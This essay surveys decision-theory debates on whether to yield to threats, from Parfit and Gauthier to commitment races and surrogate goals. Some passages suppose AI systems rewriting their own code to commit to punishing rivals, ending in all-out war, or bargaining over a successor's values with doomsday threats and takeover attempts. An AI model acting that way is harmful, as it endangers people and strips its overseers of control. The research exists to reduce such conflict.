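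Parfit was arguing against the philosopher David Gauthier. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier's early position was that people do better if they accept a theory that tells them to keep mutually beneficial agreements, even when they would gain by breaking them. Gauthier concluded that this theory is correct, not just that it is rational to believe it.

Parfit's reply starts from the self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. Suppose this theory implies that we should make ourselves believe that it is rational to ignore ruinous threats. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because ignoring such threats is irrational under the theory. If the theory is false, this implication does not support the belief, since a false theory might also imply that we should believe the Moon is blue.

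This reply also undermines the common argument that updateless decisions are rational because a causal decision theorist who expected threats would build an agent that refuses them. If causal decision theory is correct, that agent will sometimes act irrationally. If the theory is wrong, the fact that it favors building such an agent doesn't show that refusing is rational. A defender of refusal needs some other reason to judge an act by the policy it belongs to.

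### Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment

Gauthier (1994) offers such a reason in *Assure and Threaten*. He rejects his opponents' assumption that acts have a standard of success that, like the truth of a belief, doesn't depend on how the agent deliberates. He argues that if an agent wants her life to go well, she should judge a way of deliberating by how her life goes when she uses it, including the opportunities it opens up. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it.

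Gauthier's example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will give someone a million dollars if he believes at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and the scholar judges intentions well. By morning she either has the money or doesn't, so drinking gains her nothing. Gauthier thinks she should drink it anyway, because someone who knew she would have no reason to drink could not intend to.

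He thinks an agent should keep a commitment if doing so will leave her better off than if she had never made it. It is not enough that the commitment looked good when she made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat normally does not. Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if her neighbour stops helping, and he stops anyway. If she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane. If she had never made it, she would be maintaining the lane alone, which she prefers.

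Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out failed threats, including in nuclear deterrence. On that view, if making the threat was rational given what the agent knew then, she should carry it out. This is close to updateless reasoning, but Gauthier gave up the view in 1994. When a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was not in fact her best option, and he concluded that she should not ignore this.

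He then allowed commitments to whole policies. A firm may retaliate against a price cut, even at a loss, if its general policy of retaliating leaves it better off than having no such policy. But no policy can include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the threatener if it failed, because no benefit from the policy could make up for carrying out the threat.

Gauthier suggests only in passing that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to people who make them. Under his test, a victim who loses 1 by yielding and 10 by being punished should refuse if its policy has already deterred 20 demands, because refusing now brings its total loss to 10, whereas it would have lost 21 with no policy. If the policy has deterred only five demands, the victim should yield, because refusing would still bring its total loss to 10, whereas it would have lost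 only 6 with no policy.

Suppose a victim faces a single encounter, and 5% of potential threateners are unconditional, meaning they threaten whatever the victim's policy is. By Gauthier's standard, a victim that receives a threat should yield, because refusing loses 10 and having no policy would have lost 1. Because it would yield, it can't sincerely adopt a policy of refusing, so responsive threateners, who threaten only victims they expect to yield, will threaten it too. It therefore loses 1 every time, while an updateless victim, which always refuses, loses 0.5 on average. Gauthier accepted that limits on what an agent can rationally intend may prevent her from doing as well as possible.

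His test would also have an agent pay the driver who saved her life in Parfit's hitchhiker, but keep her $100 after losing the toss in the counterfactual mugging. The test therefore gives a principled way to accept some plans that require a later sacrifice while rejecting those that have turned out badly.

### Parfit's second attempt

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, discusses several revisions Gauthier made to his view. At first, Gauthier held that it is rational to act on any disposition we had good reason to acquire, and accepted that the man should refuse to hand over the coconut. Later he required that we still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better. This seems to avoid the conclusion that the man should refuse, since becoming a threat-ignorer has turned out to be a disaster for him.

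Parfit changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. A rescue party has also just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse, even though he will die. Parfit asks why he should stay a threat-ignorer "merely because this disposition once saved my life". The victim that has deterred 20 demands has the same problem, because it keeps those savings whether or not it refuses now.

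Gauthier could instead require that having the disposition be in our interests when we act. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But anyone could also rationally break a promise whenever it was safe and profitable, and Gauthier's main aim was to show that keeping promises is rational.

An updateless theory avoids this problem because it justifies refusal by the prior rather than by past benefits, so its answer would be the same if the policy had never helped the victim. But this makes it more vulnerable to Parfit's original objection, since it can require the victim to refuse even when the policy has only done harm.

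Parfit also discusses an exchange about nuclear deterrence between Gauthier and the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, but denied that it would be rational to retaliate. Gauthier answered that we can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that only the intention or disposition is necessary to the policy's success, and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

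This distinction is harder to draw when the predictor never makes mistakes, because a victim can't benefit from a disposition to refuse unless it really would refuse. But that only shows that the disposition and the act come together. Someone can think that having both is better than having neither and still regard the refusal as the harmful part.

### McClennen's resolute chooser

Edward McClennen defended sticking to plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even when she would otherwise prefer something else. He contrasts her with a sophisticated chooser, who predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans she expects to follow.

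A sophisticated victim foresees that it will yield once a threat arrives, so it rules out refusing as an option. If 5% of potential threateners are unconditional, it expects to lose 1 and would give up as much as 0.5 for a device that forced it to refuse. A resolute victim refuses without the device and keeps the 0.5. McClennen argues for resoluteness on the basis of such savings, which a sophisticated chooser would also want.

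Readers disagree about whether resoluteness is an ability to make commitments to oneself or a view about how an earlier plan should affect a present choice. Either way, it applies most naturally to someone who has made a plan. An updateless victim needs only a prior for comparing policies, not an earlier plan.

### Schwarz's one-dollar blackmail

The dispute resumed when Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper on functional decision theory to a philosophy journal. Schwarz refereed it and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In 2018 he published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He describes a man who can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin him. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional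 decision theory, he should not pay, since someone who wouldn't pay would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, because the man can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. He also disputes the claim that functional agents do better, because among people who have received a demand, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Functional agents may still do better on average across a whole population, because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz grants this for purely selfish agents, but prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they arose. The two sides can agree on how each group fares and still disagree about which comparison measures rationality.

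One of Schwarz's readers objected that agents who follow functional decision theory can't be in these situations, because a perfect blackmailer would never approach them. Schwarz replied that his blackmailer can make mistakes. Another defender argued that the victim might be only hypothetical, and that the victim's decision determines whether he is real. Schwarz answered that he is sure that he is real and that nothing he does could change that. The defender's point is easier to accept if it means only that blackmailers rarely approach people who refuse, but then it only repeats the original argument for a policy of refusing.

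In a stranger case from the same piece, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists. This result depends on treating the father's decision as another output of the son's theory, so it does not count against refusing threats in general. An updateless causal agent, whose policy has no effect on his father, would stay childless and still refuse mechanical blackmail.

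Schwarz also suggests another way to make an agent resist blackmail: change what it wants. Suppose a victim hates giving in so much that yielding feels like a loss of 10 on top of the 1 it hands over. Refusing, which loses 10, is now its best act even after the threat has arrived. Responsive threateners stay away, and the victim never has to act against its own preferences. But this pride would also make it refuse if 20% of potential threateners were unconditional. By its old standards, it would then lose 2 on average, while yielding would lose only 1. Changing preferences also does not help a victim who lacks this pride and must answer a threat now.

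### Bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that the theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what she will get from each option should choose the one that gives her most. His best-known example is Bomb, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells with small changes.

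The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. A predictor, now long dead, forecast which box she would take on seeing a bomb in the left one. It put a bomb in the left box if it forecast that she would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing there. The right box holds a glitter bomb, which would take her a few hours to clean up. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She sees a live bomb in the left box, which will burn her to death if she takes that box.

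Functional decision theory tells her to take the left box. If her policy is to take it even when she sees a bomb in it, there will almost certainly be no bomb, and she will avoid the cleaning. She will almost certainly have to clean if her policy is to take the right box when she sees a bomb. If she would pay $100 to avoid the cleaning, then judged by the probabilities before she saw the bomb, always taking the left box is better unless she values her life at more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But she can now see the bomb, and taking the right box would save her life.

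*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* is one of several replies to MacAskill. Defenders of the theory commonly compare his objection to criticising a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. Given the failure rate in the problem, people who take the left box do better in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Critics answer that this is a good reason to choose the left box before looking, but that an agent who has seen the bomb is no longer gambling. Defenders are right that the agent's prior odds were excellent, but the comparison doesn't show that she should still act on them, which is what critics dispute.

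In the original version, the predictor works by simulating the agent, so she might be the simulation. If she is, taking the left box would spare the real person the cleaning, which gives her a reason to take it only if she cares about that person. If she cares only about herself, she should take the right box, because her choice makes no difference to her in the simulation and the left box would kill her in reality.

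Bomb resembles a threat that reaches a refuser by mistake. Taking the right box corresponds to yielding and taking the left box to refusing, and the agent observes something her policy made very unlikely. Mechanical blackmail has the same structure when the blackmailer makes errors, so refusing in that case already violates Guaranteed Payoffs. But in Bomb, the dead predictor demands nothing and gains nothing if she takes the right box. People who admire refusing a blackmailer may be responding to pride or justice, and neither is at stake in Bomb.

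Bomb also leaves out unconditional threateners. Suppose there is some chance that whoever filled the boxes put a bomb in the left one without making any forecast. If the agent values her life at $10 million, taking the right box is the better policy once that chance is above one in 100,000. In a real case, few people could be confident that the chance was lower than that, and a victim could rarely trust that a threatener's error rate was close to one in a trillion trillion. An updateless agent would therefore take the right box in most realistic versions. This makes the theory less dangerous in practice, but it does not answer the objection, which is about what she should do if the stated odds are correct.

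MacAskill also argues that functional decision theory is deeply indeterminate. That charge is less of a problem for an updateless evidential theory, which doesn't require an account of what would follow if an algorithm had a different output. Bomb is a problem for both theories, since an agent following either one chooses by the prior and would take the left box.

### Is being unable to bind oneself an excuse?

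Updateful theories also have embarrassing cases. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster over two minutes. She enjoys each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 to her. But if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking any one piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every piece.

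Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised the case in 2004, say Eve's trouble is that she cannot bind herself. If she could, she would bind herself to stop after a large finite number of pieces. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states the general idea as the Binding Principle, according to which a theory's counterintuitive results do not count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

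The same excuse would cover a causal agent that yields to ordinary blackmail, because the agent would bind itself to refuse if it could do so before the blackmailer made a prediction. It would not cover a causal agent in retro blackmail, where the researcher predicts from an old copy of the agent's code. In that case the agent can bind itself but declines to. An evidential agent would bind itself, because doing so is evidence that the researcher has foreseen a refusal. The Binding Principle therefore excuses the evidential agent in both cases but the causal agent only in ordinary blackmail.

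Meacham finds the same imbalance in Newcomb's problem. When the boxes are transparent, evidential agents take both and usually end up poor. Causal decision theorists cite this against the argument that evidential agents get rich. But an evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to one box before looking. A causal agent would still take both if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, because nothing she does now can affect it. Anyone who excuses Eve on these grounds must therefore give up a standard defence of causal decision theory.

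Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem. A theory's doing well in that problem does not excuse its doing badly in the original. Knowing everything would also prevent many disasters, but we still judge theories by what they tell people who don't know everything. The ability to bind oneself would be a good excuse if no theory could avoid the bad result without it, but some theories can.

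Meacham describes "committal decision theory", which tells the agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It ranks whole strategies by her initial probabilities and utilities. The rule is nearly the same as the corrected version of Wei Dai's theory, and Meacham's draft dates from the same year as Wei Dai's first post.

People often asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial probabilities when she now has better ones. He replies that the question assumes "reasonable" means best by her current probabilities, which is the point in dispute. He thinks a theory is better supported when its advice is intuitively correct. Intuition counts against standard theories in Eve's case and, for most people, against committal theory in Bomb. Meacham admits that his theory has counterintuitive results too. For example, it tells an alcoholic to go to a bar and not drink,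 even if she expects to drink.

### Theories that would replace themselves

Some philosophers also count it against a theory if it would recommend following a different one. Brian Skyrms raised the question in 1982. Meacham calls a theory self-recommending if the way its followers would behave is among the strategies it ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their goals or fail to follow the theory, since any theory might then rank a different strategy higher.

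Causal decision theory is not self-recommending in the threat example. Before meeting anyone, a victim who follows the theory would rather be a refuser than a yielder, but will yield if a threat arrives. Meacham sees this as a reason to look for another theory, because a self-recommending theory supports its own advice. An updateless theory ranks refusing highest both before and after the threat.

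Parfit sees no defect here. He calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory, and argues that such a theory can still be true. If people follow it and become better off by believing something else, it has succeeded by its own standard. We may hope that the best theory of rationality implies that we should believe it, but he thinks we have no reason to assume so.

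An agent that follows an updateless theory can also have reason to choose a different one. Schwarz imagines someone who gives bad options to followers of functional decision theory and excellent ones to followers of causal decision theory. An engineer in that world should not build an agent that follows functional decision theory, and such an agent would not choose that theory for its successor. Defenders would exclude this world as unfair. So asking which theory an agent would choose favours updateless theories only if we count some environments and exclude others. The test does show that a causal agent has reason to change before it meets a threatener, but Parfit already accepted this in the case of the slave.

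### A theory of what to commit to

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that updateless theories and theories of rational action need not conflict, because they answer different questions. Theories of rational action are about which choice is rational now, while updateless theories are "commitment theories", about how agents should bind their future selves. The post recommends one general commitment, which is always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses when a near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. She can admit that paying would be rational and still refuse, out of something like loyalty to her past self.

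This fits Parfit's view well, since he also thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. It also means no one has to call burning to death in Bomb rational. The post's author prefers a more traditional updateless view, and thinks the truce ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the underlying metaphysical questions. But the truce separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Both sides can agree that yielding is more useful once a threat has arrived, and that being disposed to refuse is often more useful beforehand.

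People who accept the proposal can still disagree about whether such a commitment works. The post describes it as a psychological change, like deciding in the evening to get up early. If the change is so strong that the victim can't hand over the 1, it has no decision left to make when the threat arrives. Otherwise, it must still decide whether to keep the commitment, which is a question for a theory of rational action. Gauthier would tell the victim to keep the commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed. Parfit would tell it to hand over the 1.

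The two readings also give different advice to a victim who never made the commitment. According to the post, its approach makes the same recommendations as functional decision theory, but this holds only for people who commit before anyone has made a prediction about them. Suppose someone who has never thought about any of this receives her first threat. Committing now would not prevent it, so if updateless theories are only about what to commit to, she has no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares would still tell her to refuse if that was the best policy by her prior, because their theory doesn't require an earlier commitment.

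## What stops the threatener from ignoring evidence too?

An updateless victim refuses to give in no matter what it learns about a threat, which deters threateners that respond to its policy. But a threatener can likewise adopt a policy of making threats and punishing refusal no matter what it learns about the victim. A victim that takes this policy as given does best to give in. Critics therefore doubt that ignoring evidence favours victims over threateners.

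### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong set out the threatener's side in *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), a LessWrong post based on a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 if it became known. The baron can demand a payment worth 10. He chooses a policy for whether to reveal the affair if she pays and whether to reveal it if she doesn't. The countess chooses only whether to pay.

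For each policy, the baron works out what the countess would do if she knew it and treated it as fixed:

| Baron's policy | Countess's best reply | Baron's result | Countess's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never talk | don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always talk | don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Talk only if she pays | don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Talk only if she doesn't pay | pay | 10 | −10 |

He picks the last policy, blackmail. Because she pays, he never has to talk, so how much talking would hurt him doesn't matter to him. Armstrong points out that the baron could also threaten to sell his children and burn down his palace, as long as he could still commit himself to the threat.

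The model gives the baron what Armstrong calls a "superior epistemic vantage". He considers how the countess would respond to each of his policies, while she treats his policy as fixed. If the roles were reversed, she would choose never to pay, and he would keep quiet. Armstrong argues that they can't both have this advantage, because each would have to be right that the other treats their policy as fixed. The model shows that a countess who treats the baron's policy as fixed is open to blackmail, but it gives no reason why she should.

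In the comments, one reader argued that whoever commits first wins, because once the baron has publicly bound himself, it is too late for the countess to do the same. Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, replied that there is no "first". An agent's program already determines what it would do in every situation, and that program may ignore certain signals of commitment. A countess with such a program doesn't need to act before the baron, but the baron's program may ignore her signals too.

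The threat example shows what happens when both sides can do this. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the victim yields and loses 1 by punishing a refusal. As before, the victim loses 1 by yielding and 10 by being punished. Suppose also that the victim can recognise an unconditional threatener, so that it could choose to yield only to those. The results are:

| | Responsive threatener | Unconditional threatener |
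|---|---|---|
| Victim yields only to unconditional threateners | both get 0 | victim −1, threatener +1 |
| Victim refuses everyone | both get 0 | victim −10, threatener −1 |

Against any given threatener, the victim never does better by refusing everyone than by yielding to unconditional threateners. Refusing everyone can help only by stopping the threatener from being unconditional. Likewise, being unconditional helps the threatener only if it changes what the victim does. Each side therefore gains from ignoring the other only if the other still responds to it.

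### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes a more general version of this conflict. He considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, and not about how their options arose. He calls these agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation to protect.

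If two such agents play Chicken, one can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window while the other watches. The other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash. Both drivers want to do this first, so they are in a commitment race, where each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. If both throw out their steering wheels before either has looked, they crash.

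Kokotajlo stresses that whether an agent commits "first" depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time. If one driver removes her steering wheel on Monday and the other removes his on Tuesday without knowing about hers, her decision doesn't influence his. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which agents have an incentive to do early, perhaps before they have thought enough.

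Commitments meant only for defence can also conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, and the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each agent 5 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 6.7 and the second about 3.3, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If each agent adopts the standard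 that favours it, their demands will add up to about 11.7 units, and each will think it is punishing the other for demanding too much.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that people rarely make such threats or fight such costly conflicts. He replies that AI systems could commit themselves more easily and credibly than people, by altering their code. Some might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to care about their reputation. But he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

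In a game of Chicken, a driver can protect himself by wearing a blindfold. His opponent then gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel, since he can't see her do it. But wearing a blindfold is also a way of refusing to respond to the other driver, and if both wear one, each can only guess whether the other will swerve.

*Precommitments* (2026) retells the story of Odysseus, who sails past the Sirens tied to his mast while his crew row with wax in their ears. The blindfolded driver is like the crew, who can't hear what might tempt them. An updateless agent sees the evidence, just as Odysseus hears the song, but only its policy keeps it from acting on what it sees.

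### Two updateless agents can still collide

Updateless reasoning might seem to make the race to commit first unnecessary. An agent that can always follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to can think for longer and still get the benefits of committing early. This could prevent some foolish conflicts, such as those that arise because one agent had never heard of the other's standard of fairness.

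But it doesn't remove the incentive to ignore what the other side demands. If both sides ignore it, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has to choose based on its prior, and their priors may differ.

Return to the threatener that gains 1 from a victim who yields and loses 1 by punishing one who refuses. If it thinks a share *s* of victims would yield to an unconditional threat, it expects such a policy to earn:

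*s* × 1 − (1 − *s*) × 1

This is positive when *s* is above one half. Now suppose the threatener thinks 60% of victims would yield, while the victim thinks only 5% of threateners are unconditional, which is below its threshold of 10%. The threatener makes its threat and the victim refuses, so the victim loses 10 and the threatener loses 1. Each followed the policy that was best by its own prior.

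Making an exception for such collisions may not help. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses an example in its 2026 research agenda in which two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

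Each side could instead demand 60% only if the other hasn't made an incompatible commitment. But if the other side knows about this exception, it can make a high demand and wait for the side with the exception to back down. So each may keep its demand unconditional. An agent that proposes a fair division has a similar problem. It may hope that the other side will adapt to its proposal, but it has refused to adapt to the other side's demands, and the other side may reason the same way.

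The two sides don't always have equally strong reasons to give way. In the threat example, the victim loses ten times as much in a collision as the threatener, which favours the threatener. The threatener needs more than half of victims to yield, while the victim needs more than 90% of threateners to be responsive. If the threatener lost 9 instead of 1 by punishing, it would need more than 90% of victims to yield. Victims may also be able to coordinate their refusals, and a threatener can avoid any loss by making no threat. These differences may decide particular cases, but they don't give victims a general advantage.

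### Who made the threatener unconditional?

Defenders of refusal can reply that unconditional threateners often exist because somebody wanted victims to give in. For example, a company may give the clerks who deal with angry customers no authority to negotiate. A customer can't change the clerk's mind, but the company may have considered how customers would react when it set that policy.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) describe an unconditional threatener as a rock with an ultimatum, because it can't respond to anything. One commenter argues that refusing the ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock is what receives the refusal. Concealing a rock's origins would work only for a while, because victims would become suspicious of all rocks if most turned out to be made by unfair negotiators.

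A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* had already suggested a similar rule in 2010. The countess should yield only to blackmailers who would threaten her whatever her policy was, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. A threatener therefore can't gain by rewriting itself to threaten unconditionally, and nobody can gain by building a threatener that does.

Refusal deters the creation of an unconditional threatener only if the threatener's designer is responsive. A designer that foresees the refusal won't build the threatener for this victim, because doing so would lose 1. If the designer doesn't foresee the refusal, it builds the threatener anyway, and the victim loses 10 by refusing.

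Whether the victim should refuse depends on how many unconditional threateners would exist even if the victim were known to refuse. Suppose 20 of every 100 potential threateners are unconditional, and the victim can't tell them from the rest. If 15 of the 20 have designers who would have foreseen a refusal and not built them, only five would remain under a policy of refusing, and the victim would lose 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for yielding. If only five of the 20 have such designers, 15 would remain and refusing would lose 1.5.

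A designer who builds threateners for a large market may know how victims behave in general but nothing about any particular one. If 60% of victims yield, the designer earns 0.2 per victim on average. One more refuser among 1,000 victims would reduce this by only 0.002, so the designer has little reason to change its plans, and that refuser faces the same threat as everyone else.

A designer can also decline to look at victims' policies, because a designer who looks may be deterred. Moving the decision back to the designer therefore doesn't remove the threatener's original tactic. The reply works well against designers who study their victims, but it doesn't protect against those who commit without looking.

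The 2025 post originally argued that agents could easily avoid commitment races because they could take their time, needing only to commit before reading each other's commitments. A few days later, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A victim could add an exception to its policy of refusing, and yield to any agent that became a rock without foreseeing the exception. Since the exception wouldn't apply to anyone who foresaw it, it wouldn't encourage them to become rocks, and it would save the victim from some punishments.

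The updateless calculation supports the exception if the victim can recognise these rocks. But the exception also lets an agent do well by becoming a rock without thinking about how its victims will reason. An agent can't exploit this deliberately, because it would then have considered their reasoning. The exception still rewards careless commitments, so the incentive to race to commit may return.

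### Giving in some of the time

The comparisons so far assume that the victim always gives the same answer to the same kind of threat. The victim can often do better by leaving its answer partly to chance. This idea comes from discussions of the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

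Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she rejects everything below that, she gets nothing from a proposer who insists on offering her $4. She could instead accept $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 whenever she accepts, so he expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from an equal split, and she still gets $4 most of the time. She can accept $1 with a probability just under 5/9, which again leaves him expecting slightly less than $5.

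The same reasoning applies to threats. Let *G* be what the threatener gains if the victim yields, and *c* what it costs to carry out the threat. If the victim yields with probability *y*, a threat earns the threatener, on average:

*y* × *G* − (1 − *y*) × *c*

This is negative when *y* is below *c*/(*G* + *c*). A responsive threatener that can foresee this probability will then make no threat. The victim still meets unconditional threateners, so its average loss is:

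*q* × (*y* × *D* + (1 − *y*) × *H*)

Here *q* is the share of unconditional threateners, *D* is the loss from yielding, and *H* is the loss from punishment. If *G* and *c* are both 1, the victim can yield just under half the time. With *D* = 1, *H* = 10 and *q* = 0.05, its average loss is then about 0.275, compared with 0.5 if it always refuses. This mixed policy beats always yielding as long as unconditional threateners make up less than about 18% of potential threateners, while always refusing does so only below 10%.

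The benefit is larger when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener more. Armstrong's baron would gain 10 from a payment and lose 100 by talking. The countess could therefore pay nine times in ten and still deter him, because he would expect to gain 9 from her payments and lose 10 from her refusals. If he turned out to be unconditional, she would lose 19 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing.

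In mechanical blackmail, where the demand is for $1,000 and publication costs each side $1,000,000, the victim could pay almost 99.9% of the time and still deter a blackmailer who weighs expected gains against losses, though not one who just predicts whether she is more likely to pay than not. Against an unconditional blackmailer, she would lose about $2,000 on average instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose by always refusing.

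The victim must still be updateless to follow this policy, because its random choice will sometimes be to refuse when yielding would lose less. The policy also depends on what the victim knows about the threatener. Suppose the victim yields half the time because it thinks the threatener would gain 1, but the real gain is 1.5. The threatener then expects to gain 0.25 from each threat, so responsive threateners threaten the victim as well. The victim loses 5.5 on average, far more than if it always yielded. It could leave a margin by yielding only 30% of the time. Its average loss would then be 0.365, and it would deter responsive threateners whose gain was up to about 2.3. A victim that knows nothing about what the threatener stands to gain or lose cannot safely choose any probability of yielding above zero, so supporters of the mixed policy advise it to always refuse.

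Another objection from commenters is that a proposer may be able to try again. If he first tries to keep $9, the responder accepts about five times in nine. If she rejects that offer, he proposes an equal split and she accepts. This strategy earns him about $7.20 on average. She could prevent this by rejecting every later offer, including a fair one. But then she would also lose deals with people who had an honest reason to improve their offer, such as discovering that their alternative was worse than they thought.

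Nobody has yet derived the rule from a general decision theory. In the Ultimatum game, the rule also depends on a prior judgement about what is fair. A proposer who thinks he deserves $6 could use the same method to pressure a responder who thinks he deserves $5. The mixed policy reduces the loss from meeting someone who won't adapt, but it doesn't give that person a reason to adapt.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggests another way to limit the damage. Two sides decide how much of a pie to claim before seeing each other's claims. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty lowers the other side's share and so triggers a further penalty, until both sides are left with 47%. A small disagreement therefore leaves each side with 3%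 of the pie less than an even split would, instead of starting a war. The author came to consider this the more promising part of the post, but it works only if the two claims are nearly compatible.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Some researchers try to make conflict less destructive when nobody gives way, without settling who should. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement in a 2022 paper. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines it as a change to how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and they can keep making the same demands as before.

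One example is a surrogate goal, which gives threateners something harmless to threaten. Suppose a company designs its AI negotiator to care about the deletion of a worthless digital token as much as about a real loss of 10, or slightly more. Threateners can now threaten the token, and the system gives in exactly as often as it would to a real threat. If it refuses, the threatener deletes the token and the company loses nothing it originally cared about.

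With 5% unconditional threateners, a policy of always refusing would then lose 0 instead of 0.5 by the company's original standards. A policy of yielding half the time would lose 0.025 instead of 0.275. These figures assume that every unconditional threatener accepts the substitute, but a sect that punishes refusals as a religious duty might insist on doing real harm.

The threatener must also lose almost as much by deleting the token as by carrying out the real threat, but slightly less, so that it prefers deletion. If it lost only 0.1 instead of 1, it would gain on average from making threats whenever the victim yielded more than about 9% of the time. A victim that yielded half the time would then attract threats that it had previously deterred.

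Another example is simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The agenda also describes two systems bargaining over the values of their successor. One demands an equal share, while the other demands 80% and threatens to use a doomsday device. They could keep these demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, each will try to take over without using such a device. The resulting conflict would be less destructive for both. The agenda mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

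These arrangements can change how much is lost when both sides hold firm, but they don't answer the symmetry objection. The victim still has to decide when to yield, and the threatener can still ignore the victim's policy.

Each party also has to want to join the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that people may demand more if they know that a failed negotiation will lead only to a simulated war. The others will then be better off staying out, unless they can check that joining won't raise demands. Suppose one party demands 60% whether or not the other joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other would stay out. Once the demand is fixed, the other party loses nothing by joining, but the prospect of a safer conflict has already raised the demand. Researchers haven't settled whether an arrangement has to prevent this too.

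The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. According to the agenda, Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that parties can overcome these difficulties under certain assumptions. Each then prefers to join, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the others' demands. The parties must be able to verify how each would have behaved in other circumstances, must not expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join, and must commit independently of each other. Unpublished work at the centre suggests that the last assumption may not be essential.

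An agent may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Once it cares about the token, it has a reason to avoid demands that would put the token at risk. If it sets its demands before it cares about the token, it can make them more aggressive and leave its successor to deal with the threats that follow.

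## What if the prior was wrong, or left something out?

An agent that binds itself early, whether to get ahead of a rival or to protect something it cares about, must rely on its beliefs at the time. An updateless agent relies on its prior in the same way. If the prior was wrong about threateners, the policy will be wrong too, and evidence about a particular threat won't correct it.

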